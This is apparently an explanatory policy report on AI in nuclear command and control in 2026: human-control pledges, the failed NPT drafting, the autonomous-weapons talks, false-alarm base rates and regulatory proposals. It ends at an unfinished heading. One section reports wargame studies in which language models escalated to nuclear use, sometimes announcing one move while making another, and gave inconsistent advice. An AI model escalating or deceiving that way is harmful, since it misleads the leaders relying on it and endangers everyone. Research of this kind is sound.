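The United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The commitment closely follows the one in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Before making this commitment, the second Trump administration had affirmed the idea mainly in a joint statement with Britain and France.

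The word "informing" matters more as software does more of the informing. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told a House committee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". This use is compatible with the American promise if a person checks the software's output before it reaches the president. Neither the promise nor Correll's testimony specifies at what point a person does this.

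Russia's report was the bigger change. In it, Russia assigned people "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach "an immutable constant" despite technological progress. It also noted that under Russian doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. *Messages from Moscow*, from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, describes the statement as encouraging and, to the writer's knowledge, the first of its kind from Russia.

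With Russia's report, all five nuclear-weapon states had affirmed human control in some form. India and Pakistan had told the General Assembly's First Committee in 2025 that humans would decide on nuclear use. Israel and North Korea were the only nuclear-armed states not known to have given such an assurance.

The Russian wording is loose, however. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than the decision to launch, but a "decisive role" for people still allows machines to do almost everything else. In the test case, the leader's judgment is decisive even if everything the leader knows about the attack comes from the AI system.

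### How the treaty conference drafted its wording on AI

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN and the conference president, tried to avoid the last-minute drafting that had hurt earlier conferences. He circulated a first version of the final document, the "zero draft", on 6 May, with more than two weeks left to negotiate.

The zero draft called for effectively maintaining human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted the text to require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure human control over decisions on nuclear use. This would have filled a gap in the Seoul Blueprint, which stressed human control without stating who must maintain it. Several states also complained that the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command and control.

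The same draft called for measures against other risks from new technology, including interference with command systems and "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". Forces are entangled when they share equipment, such as a satellite that watches for both conventional and nuclear missiles. An enemy that disables the satellite to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. Entanglement would make the test case more dangerous, because an AI system could lose some of its data when its owner had most reason to suspect an attack.

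Viet issued a revised draft, Rev. 1, on 13 May and told delegates that it was "our best chance for consensus". In response to the complaints, the draft referred to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Rev. 2 followed a few days later with stronger language on human control, calling for its "full and effective maintenance at all times".

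Rev. 2 also urged the nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war". Its examples included keeping weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and making agreements to exchange notices and data. These measures would have done more to address the test case than the sentence on human control. A leader whose missiles are not ready to fire within minutes has less reason to act on an unconfirmed estimate, and staff can check the estimate against a notice of a planned missile test.

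On 21 May, the day before the conference was due to end, Viet circulated Rev. 3. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that all the previous version's explicit language on human control had gone. A list of possible subjects for risk reduction still included "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", but AI no longer appeared by name. The nuclear-weapon states were now only to "explore voluntary measures", and a new clause noted that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures".

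The final version, Rev. 4, did not restore the wording, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

| Draft | Date | Human control | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | "Effective" control at all times | Measures against risks from emerging technologies |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Kept | AI named as a particular risk |
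| Rev. 2 | Between 13 and 21 May | "Full and effective" control at all times | Measures to reduce risks from AI |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Removed | Discussions on "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Rev. 4 | Final draft | Absent | Discussions on "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |

The text left in Rev. 4 was about as weak as the unadopted draft of the 2022 conference, which had called for "regular dialogue" on emerging technologies and nuclear risk. Its main addition was the word "benefits", which would have met a complaint by the United States, Britain and France that resolution 80/23 neglected the benefits of AI.

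### Whether Russia alone opposed the wording

InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control in earlier drafts. This is plausible because Russia had urged other states to vote against resolution 80/23 in 2025. Britain, France and the United States had been promising human control since 2022, so a sentence calling for it would have required little change from them.

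But no other account of the conference confirms the claim, and some of the evidence suggests that Russia was not alone. Elbahtimy wrote that the deletion would ease the objections of "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", in the plural. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states "worked together to methodically eliminate" commitments to specific action from the drafts. That passage is about steps to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons, and does not mention human control.

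Delegates' statements in open meetings are also a poor guide to who wanted a passage removed. Rev. 1 included a request that the United States and Russia keep to the limits of New START, which had expired in February. In the third week, the Arms Control Association noted that no nuclear-armed state had so far objected to the request. It was nevertheless absent from Rev. 3, and Elbahtimy saw its removal as a way to avoid friction with Washington. A government that disliked the sentence on human control could likewise have told Viet so in private.

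The size of the cuts makes it even harder to assign responsibility. Rev. 2 had 93 operative paragraphs and Rev. 3 had 45. By the end, Viet had also removed a call for no-first-use policies, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and a paragraph on the sharing of nuclear weapons among allies. Viet may have cut the wording on human control because one state insisted, or to remove anything that might give a nuclear-weapon state a reason to refuse the whole document. At most, the record supports the claim that Russia may have been the only state to oppose the AI language openly. It does not establish that the wording would have survived if Russia had accepted it.

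Russia's position would also have been odd, because it told the conference in its national report that same month that people play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. If it objected, it must have been to having a collective text on the subject, as the nuclear-armed states had in the General Assembly vote of 2025.

Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had more success at the same conference. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear test explosions but has never entered into force. The United States tried to remove language supporting it, but the "vast majority" of states prevented this, according to Flatoff and Kimball. Those states could point to the treaty's 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, and to commitments that earlier review conferences had adopted by consensus. No review conference had ever adopted a sentence on human control, so that sentence was probably easier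 to give up because its supporters could not accuse anyone of going back on an agreement.

### Why the conference failed

The wording on AI had already been removed when the conference collapsed. The main cause of the collapse was a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, two months before the conference opened. Some of the sites they attacked were under international safeguards.

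The quarrel began on the first morning, when the United States objected to Iran becoming one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United Arab Emirates supported the objection, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). They let the appointment go ahead but dissociated themselves from it.

Iran and the United States then disagreed over what the final document would say about Iran. The zero draft criticized Iran's record on safeguards but also noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran objected to the first passage and the United States to the second. Viet tried several versions. The last contained a single sentence on Iran, which said that it "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The sentence was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text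 still in dispute.

Article II already bars Iran, as a non-nuclear-weapon state, from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, so the sentence would have changed little in law. But it singled out Iran, and the document no longer mentioned the attacks on Iran's facilities. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the Americans insisted on keeping the reference to Iran and that Iran refused to accept it.

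On 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption. He told reporters that "No one [state] blocked consensus", because he had not asked the conference to decide. He called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure but said other parts had caused difficulties too. In the last round, for example, he had dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected. The cuts upset Japan, South Korea and several European states.

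The American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev. 4 and blamed Iran for preventing one. Russia and China also regretted the outcome. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, credits Viet's early first draft and calm manner with bringing the parties "remarkably close" to agreement. If they had agreed, the document would still have contained nothing on human control.

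### What else the parties lost

The failed document contained one new procedure that could have helped with AI. Under Rev. 3, review conferences would hold a separate session on each nuclear-weapon state's national report, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would collect questions from other governments in advance. The final draft kept structured, in-person discussions of the reports.

Mexico could have used such a session to ask the United States who checks a program's output before it reaches the president, or to ask Russia what a "decisive role" means. Both governments could have refused to answer, and no inspector would have examined their systems, but refusing in front of the other parties is politically damaging. There is currently no forum where each nuclear-weapon state is asked such questions in turn.

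On the last day, the United States proposed to save the seven paragraphs on the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan agreed. Russia opposed removing provisions from the text, and China said that states could not select one part of a package. Viet concluded that this proposal had no consensus either. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, summed up the final days with the negotiators' rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Under that rule, a dispute about Iran could also block a procedure for questioning the nuclear-weapon states.

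The next preparatory meeting is due in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031. The treaty's other duties remain in force, but for about two years its parties will have no regular meeting at which to discuss AI again.

### Talks among the nuclear-weapon states

Russia argued in 2025 that nuclear-armed states should discuss such matters among themselves. At the treaty conference, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state in the American delegation, called for talks on strategic stability and arms control among all five nuclear-weapon states. Such talks might have suited Russia's purpose.

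The Americans named transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing as subjects. AI in early warning would fit under risk reduction, but the proposal was vague. The Arms Control Association could not see how it differed from the "P5 process", a dialogue the five have held since 2007 with few results.

China rejected the offer. Its director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, said on 29 April that the United States was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others and that China had "no interest" in such talks. China has proposed a treaty in which the five powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Britain, France and the United States repeated the call for five-power talks on 21 May, the same day that Viet issued the draft that left out human control.

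Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May, while the conference was discussing Rev. 1. The meeting was an obvious occasion to reaffirm the statement on human control that Xi had made with Joe Biden in Lima. When asked the next day whether they had discussed nuclear matters, Trump said that "denuclearization" had come up and that he had received "a very positive response". He added, "I don't want to say anybody committed". Trump did not mention AI in the answers quoted by the Arms Control Association.

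Two months later, the association said that the major nuclear-weapon states had so far failed to hold sustained talks, in pairs or as a group, on how each applies the "human in the loop" principle. The lack of such talks matters more than the lack of another joint statement, because all five states now publicly accept the principle. The useful subject for talks would be what it requires of their officers and software.

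### The Geneva exchanges on military AI

The informal exchanges on military AI under General Assembly resolution 80/58 dealt mostly with conventional operations, although some participants warned about AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association accurately called the exchanges inconclusive, but the participants had no mandate to agree on anything.

Unlike the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the exchanges have the advantage that India, Pakistan and Israel can take part. They can also deal with AI in conventional forces, which Pakistan had wanted resolution 80/23 to cover. However, nuclear command becomes one topic among many.

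### The talks on autonomous weapons

Geneva also hosts much older talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only North Korea is not a party to the convention.

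The parties began meeting informally in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2023 they gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". They deliberately left open whether the instrument would be binding. States that want a treaty could therefore treat the elements as a first draft, while opponents could treat them as material for guidelines.

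The compromise kept everyone in the talks but postponed the main disagreement. Almost halfway through the mandate, Reaching Critical Will wrote in its *September 2024 E-News* (2024) that the group "couldn't be further away from agreeing to a meaningful outcome". The organization campaigns for strict limits on autonomous weapons, so its standard for a meaningful outcome is high.

Nuclear command systems fall largely outside these talks for two reasons. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so states that want to keep nuclear weapons out of the discussion can point to its title. The consensus rule also gives eight nuclear-armed states a veto.

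The other reason is that the AI system in the test case would not meet the group's description of an autonomous weapon, even if states extended the convention's rules to nuclear forces. The group's draft texts describe such a weapon as one combined with technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening. The system in the test case cannot attack anything, and a person intervenes between its estimate and the launch.

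The exclusion is less clear for some delivery systems. A nuclear-armed underwater drone that chose its own target would fit the description of an autonomous weapon except for its warhead. The talks might fully cover a conventionally armed drone that could find and attack missile submarines, and such a drone could threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore reduce nuclear risk by restricting conventional weapons of this kind.

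The Geneva talks might also help with definitions. Delegates there have spent years discussing what human judgment and control over a weapon should mean in practice, which no text on nuclear weapons has defined. If they agreed on a meaning, diplomats could propose adapting it to nuclear command. It would fit imperfectly, because control over a drone's attack concerns targets, places and times, whereas a leader who receives a missile warning mainly needs reliable information.

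The group's mandate ended with the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which closed in Geneva on 20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The conference adopted a final declaration and approved estimated costs for 2027, but its public report did not show whether negotiations on binding rules would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported the next day that governments had agreed to keep talking but had made no firm commitment to restrain these weapons.

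That result is a reason to doubt that declarations on military AI will lead to binding rules for nuclear command. Supporters of the declarations expect binding rules to grow out of shared practice and discussion. Twelve years of discussion on autonomous weapons had not produced a binding rule, although many states wanted one and the subject is less secret than nuclear warning.

### The General Assembly in the autumn

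Campaigners frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva have looked to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is 45 more than voted for resolution 80/23, on nuclear command, a year earlier. The difference indicates how much easier it is to find support for a text on autonomous weapons, though neither kind of resolution is binding.

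Resolution 80/23 had put the use of AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for the same session. It is unclear whether the First Committee adopted a successor resolution. A second vote would be informative mainly because Russia and the United States voted against the first resolution and later told the treaty conference that humans remain in charge of their nuclear weapons.

### The prohibition treaty's conference

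The year's last meeting on the subject was the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. On the final day, the treaty's parties called for human control over nuclear weapons.

The parties have no nuclear weapons, so the call could only concern the arsenals of absent governments. It creates no duty for those governments, and the treaty's approach to the test case is still to remove the weapons.

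The call marks a change among opponents of nuclear weapons. In 2023, by Depp's account, many states were unwilling to endorse such a sentence because they feared it would legitimize the weapons. By the end of 2026, the states most opposed to the weapons were themselves asking for human control. The governments that had first promised human control were still repeating the promise for themselves, but they had not secured it in the one 2026 document that all five nuclear-weapon states might have adopted together.

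## What a promise of human control covers, and proposals to go further

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. How well these promises protect against a mistaken launch depends on how much of the work leading up to a decision they cover. People and machines do some of that work years in advance.

### The steps that the promises reach

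The table compares two kinds of promise. Some, such as the Lima statement, cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others follow the British, French and American wording of 2022 and also cover the actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision.

| Step | Promise about the decision alone | Promise that adds informing and executing | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets in peacetime | Not covered | Unclear | Whether a plan from years earlier "informs" the decision |
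| Detecting a possible launch | Not covered | Covered if the state calls it critical | Whether a person must see the raw sensor data |
| Assessing the alert | Not covered | Covered if critical | Whether reading the software's estimate is enough |
| Preparing options | Not covered | Covered if critical | Whether a person must check what the software left out |
| Deciding on use | Covered | Covered | How much time and independent information the leader needs |
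| Sending the order | Not covered | Covered if critical | Whether a leader may switch on automatic sending in advance |
| Delivering the weapon | Not covered | Unclear | Whether the weapon may choose its own route or target |
| Searching for enemy forces with conventional systems | Not covered | Not covered | Whether any limit applies |

The first row is easy to overlook because the planning happens before a crisis. In the United States, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans, as Su and colleagues describe. A president in a crisis chooses mostly among options that others have prepared. If software had ranked the targets, it would have shaped the president's decision long before the crisis began.

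Neither kind of promise deals with launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, based on sensor data alone. Su and colleagues find that states with this option seem increasingly committed to it, despite long debate about its dangers. A leader who plans to launch on warning has only a few minutes to judge the alert, even if the government has promised human control.

Some assurances are also less permanent than they sound. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the armed forces had not yet fully studied the technology. That is a judgment about AI in 2024, and it could change.

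The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can define meaningful human control when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when events move so fast that leaders have to depend on them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. In all these cases a human would still make the decision, so the government would have kept its promise of human control.

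### Two Soviet alarms in 1983

The best-known example used to argue for human control is the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov's handling of the false alarm of 26 September 1983. The satellite system indicated one American missile and then four more, but Petrov did not report an attack to his superiors. He later said that he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off high clouds apparently caused the false alarm.

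*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that a report of an attack could have led the Soviet leaders to order retaliation at once. Petrov had no authority to launch. His job was to assess warnings, a step that a promise of human control over the launch decision alone does not cover. If he had passed the warning on and the leadership had fired, humans would still have made the decision.

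The AI system in the test case could remove each of Petrov's reasons for doubt. It merges satellite and radar data into one estimate, so the leader might never learn that the radars detected nothing. It might have a long record of being right. It also presents its result to the leader, perhaps without an officer like Petrov checking it first. However, a program trained on enough images of sunlit clouds might not have raised the alarm.

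A computer contributed to a second scare that autumn. The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive, which biased its output. A 1990 report by an American presidential advisory board, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, linked this to the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher readiness. VRYAN influenced how likely an attack seemed before any alert, and that expectation greatly affects how people interpret an alert. The program did not detect missiles and could not launch them.

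### How likely an alert is to be true

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on a given day. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a million days, there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about a thousand false alarms. The chance that a particular alert means an attack is therefore:

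(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

A staff officer could truthfully tell the leader that the system was "99% accurate", but that figure is not the probability that an alarm signals a real attack. That probability would stay at about 0.1% even if the system detected every attack, because false alarms would still outnumber real attacks by a thousand to one.

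Reducing false alarms helps more. If better software cut them tenfold, to one day in 10,000, the share of alerts that meant a real attack would rise to only about 1%. For an alert to be as likely true as false, false alarms would have to fall to about one in a million days, or one every 2,700 years.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alert.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarm on one day in 1,000 | False alarm on one day in 10,000 |
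|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| One in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

The bottom row might describe a severe crisis. The same alert from the same software then means something very different, because interpreting it depends on a political judgment that sensors can't supply. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack on any given day. A leader who took that estimate from a program like VRYAN would be relying on software for both the alert and the judgment needed to interpret it.

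A second warning system would help more than the tenfold improvement, provided that its errors were independent of the first system's. If each system raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand, both would raise one on the same day about once in a million days. Even in the quiet conditions of the top row, an alert from both would then mean an attack about half the time. This is why the radars' silence in 1983 was so informative. Merging the two sources in a single program can destroy the benefit, because one mistake can then affect both.

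No instrument sets a maximum rate of false alarms or requires a second, independent source. The American declaration of 2023 calls for "rigorous testing" but gives no figure. States would struggle to agree on one because a system that ignores more doubtful signals is also more likely to miss a real attack. A state confident that its submarines would survive a first strike can accept that risk more easily than one with a few vulnerable launchers. Su and colleagues observe that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike gives states a reason to adopt AI more quickly. Governments also keep their systems' error rates secret, since an enemy could exploit them. Nobody can measure how well a system detects a real nuclear attack, because none has happened since such systems have existed.

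These are good objections to a single international number, but a government could still set its own and have independent people test the system against it.

### People who take advice from software

If false alarms fell from one every three years to one every 27 years, few of the officers on duty would ever have seen one, and they might trust the machine more than Petrov did.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested this kind of trust in future officers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, sometimes wrong, and participants could change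 their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those figures understate the problem because the AI was right in many of those trials. When it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between participants, were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

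The study suggests that over-reliance is not inevitable and that military education may reduce it, though it cannot prove that education was the cause. It is weaker evidence about a nuclear command, because participants in the easier rounds could check the picture against a guide, while the leader in the test case has little to check the estimate against. Participants also faced no consequences for mistakes. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raises no alarm.

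The study's most important limit may be that the adviser was wrong far more often than a working warning system would be, because the researchers chose at random whether its advice was right. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets may therefore have been more alert than officers who had worked for years with a machine that was nearly always right.

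More distrust would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A leader could make the same mistake with software that correctly reported no attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

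The West Point experiment is relevant to how a warning is assessed. Language models are more likely to matter when staff prepare options for the leader. Two studies from 2026 examined what these models recommend or do.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one move while making another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened in three games, once because a model chose it and twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear move. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

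Time pressure seemed to matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one. If this holds more generally, a model that seemed restrained in an unhurried test might behave differently in the half-hour between a warning and an explosion. The finding is tentative because the games with deadlines also had different plots.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, varied which country had the leading role, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could show restraint, or threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to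 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying than the average. The answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

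The difference between 95% of games and under 2% of answers comes mostly from the studies' designs. Payne's models played to win over many turns, and a game counted towards the 95% if either side made a single nuclear strike. Neither figure estimates how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real command. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had no human experts answer them for comparison, so their results don't show whether experts would have been more consistent. Both studies tested particular versions of commercial models, without the secret data, special training and human staff that a command would add.

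Neither study tested a system that interprets radar data, so they provide little evidence about the test case. But they are a good reason to be wary if its owner next considers buying a system that recommends how to respond to the estimate.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also give up human control on purpose, to make its threats easier to believe. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, since a sensible leader would back down. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader no longer can. The usual comparison is with two drivers heading for each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window so the other can see that he is unable to swerve.

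Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. Participants read either a vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. All three samples produced some evidence that automation added to the effect, but the researchers called it "somewhat inconsistent". In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) state more firmly that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to give in, but their earlier wording is the safer guide.

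Members of the public, but not members of parliament, also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely. The experiment cannot show whether a real prime minister would yield, or whether Russia would dare to build such a system. Participants were also told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of that.

The Soviet Union's Cold War system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, was designed to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter might well satisfy a promise of human control because a human made the final decision, even though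 that officer would have had almost no information except the system's output.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Inspectors can count missiles, and a state would gain little by hiding one more. Software is harder to inspect, because a state could replace a program as soon as the inspectors left, and a computer looks the same from the outside whether it runs an old set of rules or a new model. Even full access would not be enough, because nobody, including the model's owner, can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from its code. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use.

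An inspector who saw how the software worked could also learn how to deceive it. Human judgment is the hardest part of human control to check, because a camera in a command post cannot show whether an officer weighed the evidence or simply pressed a key.

Some measures work without such access. A government knows whether a rival sent notice of a missile test or answered a call. Satellites can partly confirm that a country stores its warheads separately from its missiles, and such a country cannot launch within minutes, whatever its software shows. A government also has its own reason to test its warning system properly, because a false alarm could lead to its destruction.

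### Red lines for particular functions

The strictest proposals would ban AI from certain tasks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a ban on AI systems that make nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight. It also proposes either banning AI advice on nuclear strategy or placing strict technical limits on it.

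Su and colleagues suggest a narrower ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, since states could otherwise relabel a nuclear drone as conventional. States usually find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet have, and no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in service, although Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

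A ban on autonomous weapons or machine decisions would change nothing in the test case, because a person makes the decision. A ban on advice might cover it, depending on whether an estimate of an attack counts as advice. The strongest objection to a ban wide enough to stop this system is that it would also stop software that recognized a false alarm. Such a ban would also require states to agree on a definition of AI. The bans that states might accept are therefore those that would have the least effect in this case.

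### National fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how well a state's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct such reviews and include AI in them. According to Su and colleagues, the United States conducted one in 2022. They want future reviews to consider technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

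Older reviews could assume that a system mostly behaves as its designers intended and that tests can confirm this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that both assumptions may be wrong for AI.

This proposal would add more to the test case than any other a government could adopt alone. Reviewers with security clearance could measure the false-alarm rate on recorded data, check whether satellite and radar results reach the leader separately, and observe how officers respond to a simulated error. They could recommend removing the system. The state would not have to reveal anything to a rival.

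For the same reason, other countries gain little assurance from it. A rival cannot tell a thorough review from a superficial one, or know whether the government followed the advice. Qualified reviewers may also be scarce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative itself says that most builders of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. States could ease this shortage by sharing methods. Su and colleagues point to earlier cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization.

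### A joint statement by the nuclear powers

Su and colleagues also want the five nuclear-weapon states, and if possible all nine nuclear-armed states, to confirm human control explicitly, perhaps with an endorsement from the UN Security Council. The United States and China could start with a fuller version of the Lima statement. This would take little time or effort, and it would make it more embarrassing to back out later.

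Restating the principle would change nothing in the test case. Some specialists, quoted by Su and colleagues, regard such commitments as "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks. This is the strongest objection, and the record of the existing promises supports it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

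In such a statement, the governments could promise, for example, that a trained officer will examine every alert before it reaches the leader, and that the leader will see results from two independent kinds of sensor. The owner of the system in the test case would then have to change that system. But a more precise promise would reveal more about a country's command system, and China and Britain have objected to that kind of disclosure before. China has also refused five-power talks.

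### Notices, hotlines and rules of conduct

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and agreed in 2013 to add a link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues propose similar lines for incidents involving AI, and consider them especially relevant to India and Pakistan. They also suggest rules of conduct modelled on the American-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Such rules could govern, for instance, how underwater drones behave near another country's missile submarines. In late 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States were already planning to test AI that processes sonar data to help track Chinese submarines.

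In the test case, a hotline call would be one of the few sources of information that do not pass through the software. But a denial would prove little by itself, because a country would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. This is the strongest objection to relying on hotlines. Leaders may also fail to use them, as India did after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022.

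Under their 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia must still notify each other before missile launches, and such a notice is better evidence than a denial. An attacker could send a false notice, but it would account for only the launch it described, not a barrage of hundreds. Extending the practice to more nuclear-armed states would not require them to agree on what AI is.

### A binding treaty

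The proposals so far could all be voluntary. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls for formal, binding prohibitions on AI in the chain of systems for using nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues see a formal framework as a distant goal. They consider blanket bans unlikely because states want the advantages AI may bring. They also think a new forum is unrealistic while relations among the nuclear-armed states are so poor. They would start with existing meetings and perhaps a UN study in which governments would say which risks worry them most.

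A treaty would give other countries a legal right to complain about the system in the test case, if its terms covered early warning. It would also be more likely than a presidential statement to survive a change of government. The strongest objection is that nobody could detect a breach, so a dishonest state would gain an advantage over a careful one that limited itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in violation of it.

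The objection is strong against a treaty that bans particular software, but weaker against one that requires launch notices, lower alert levels or regular reviews with a published summary, because other parties could observe at least some of the compliance. The second kind of treaty would address the danger more than AI itself.

### Whether a new treaty is needed at all

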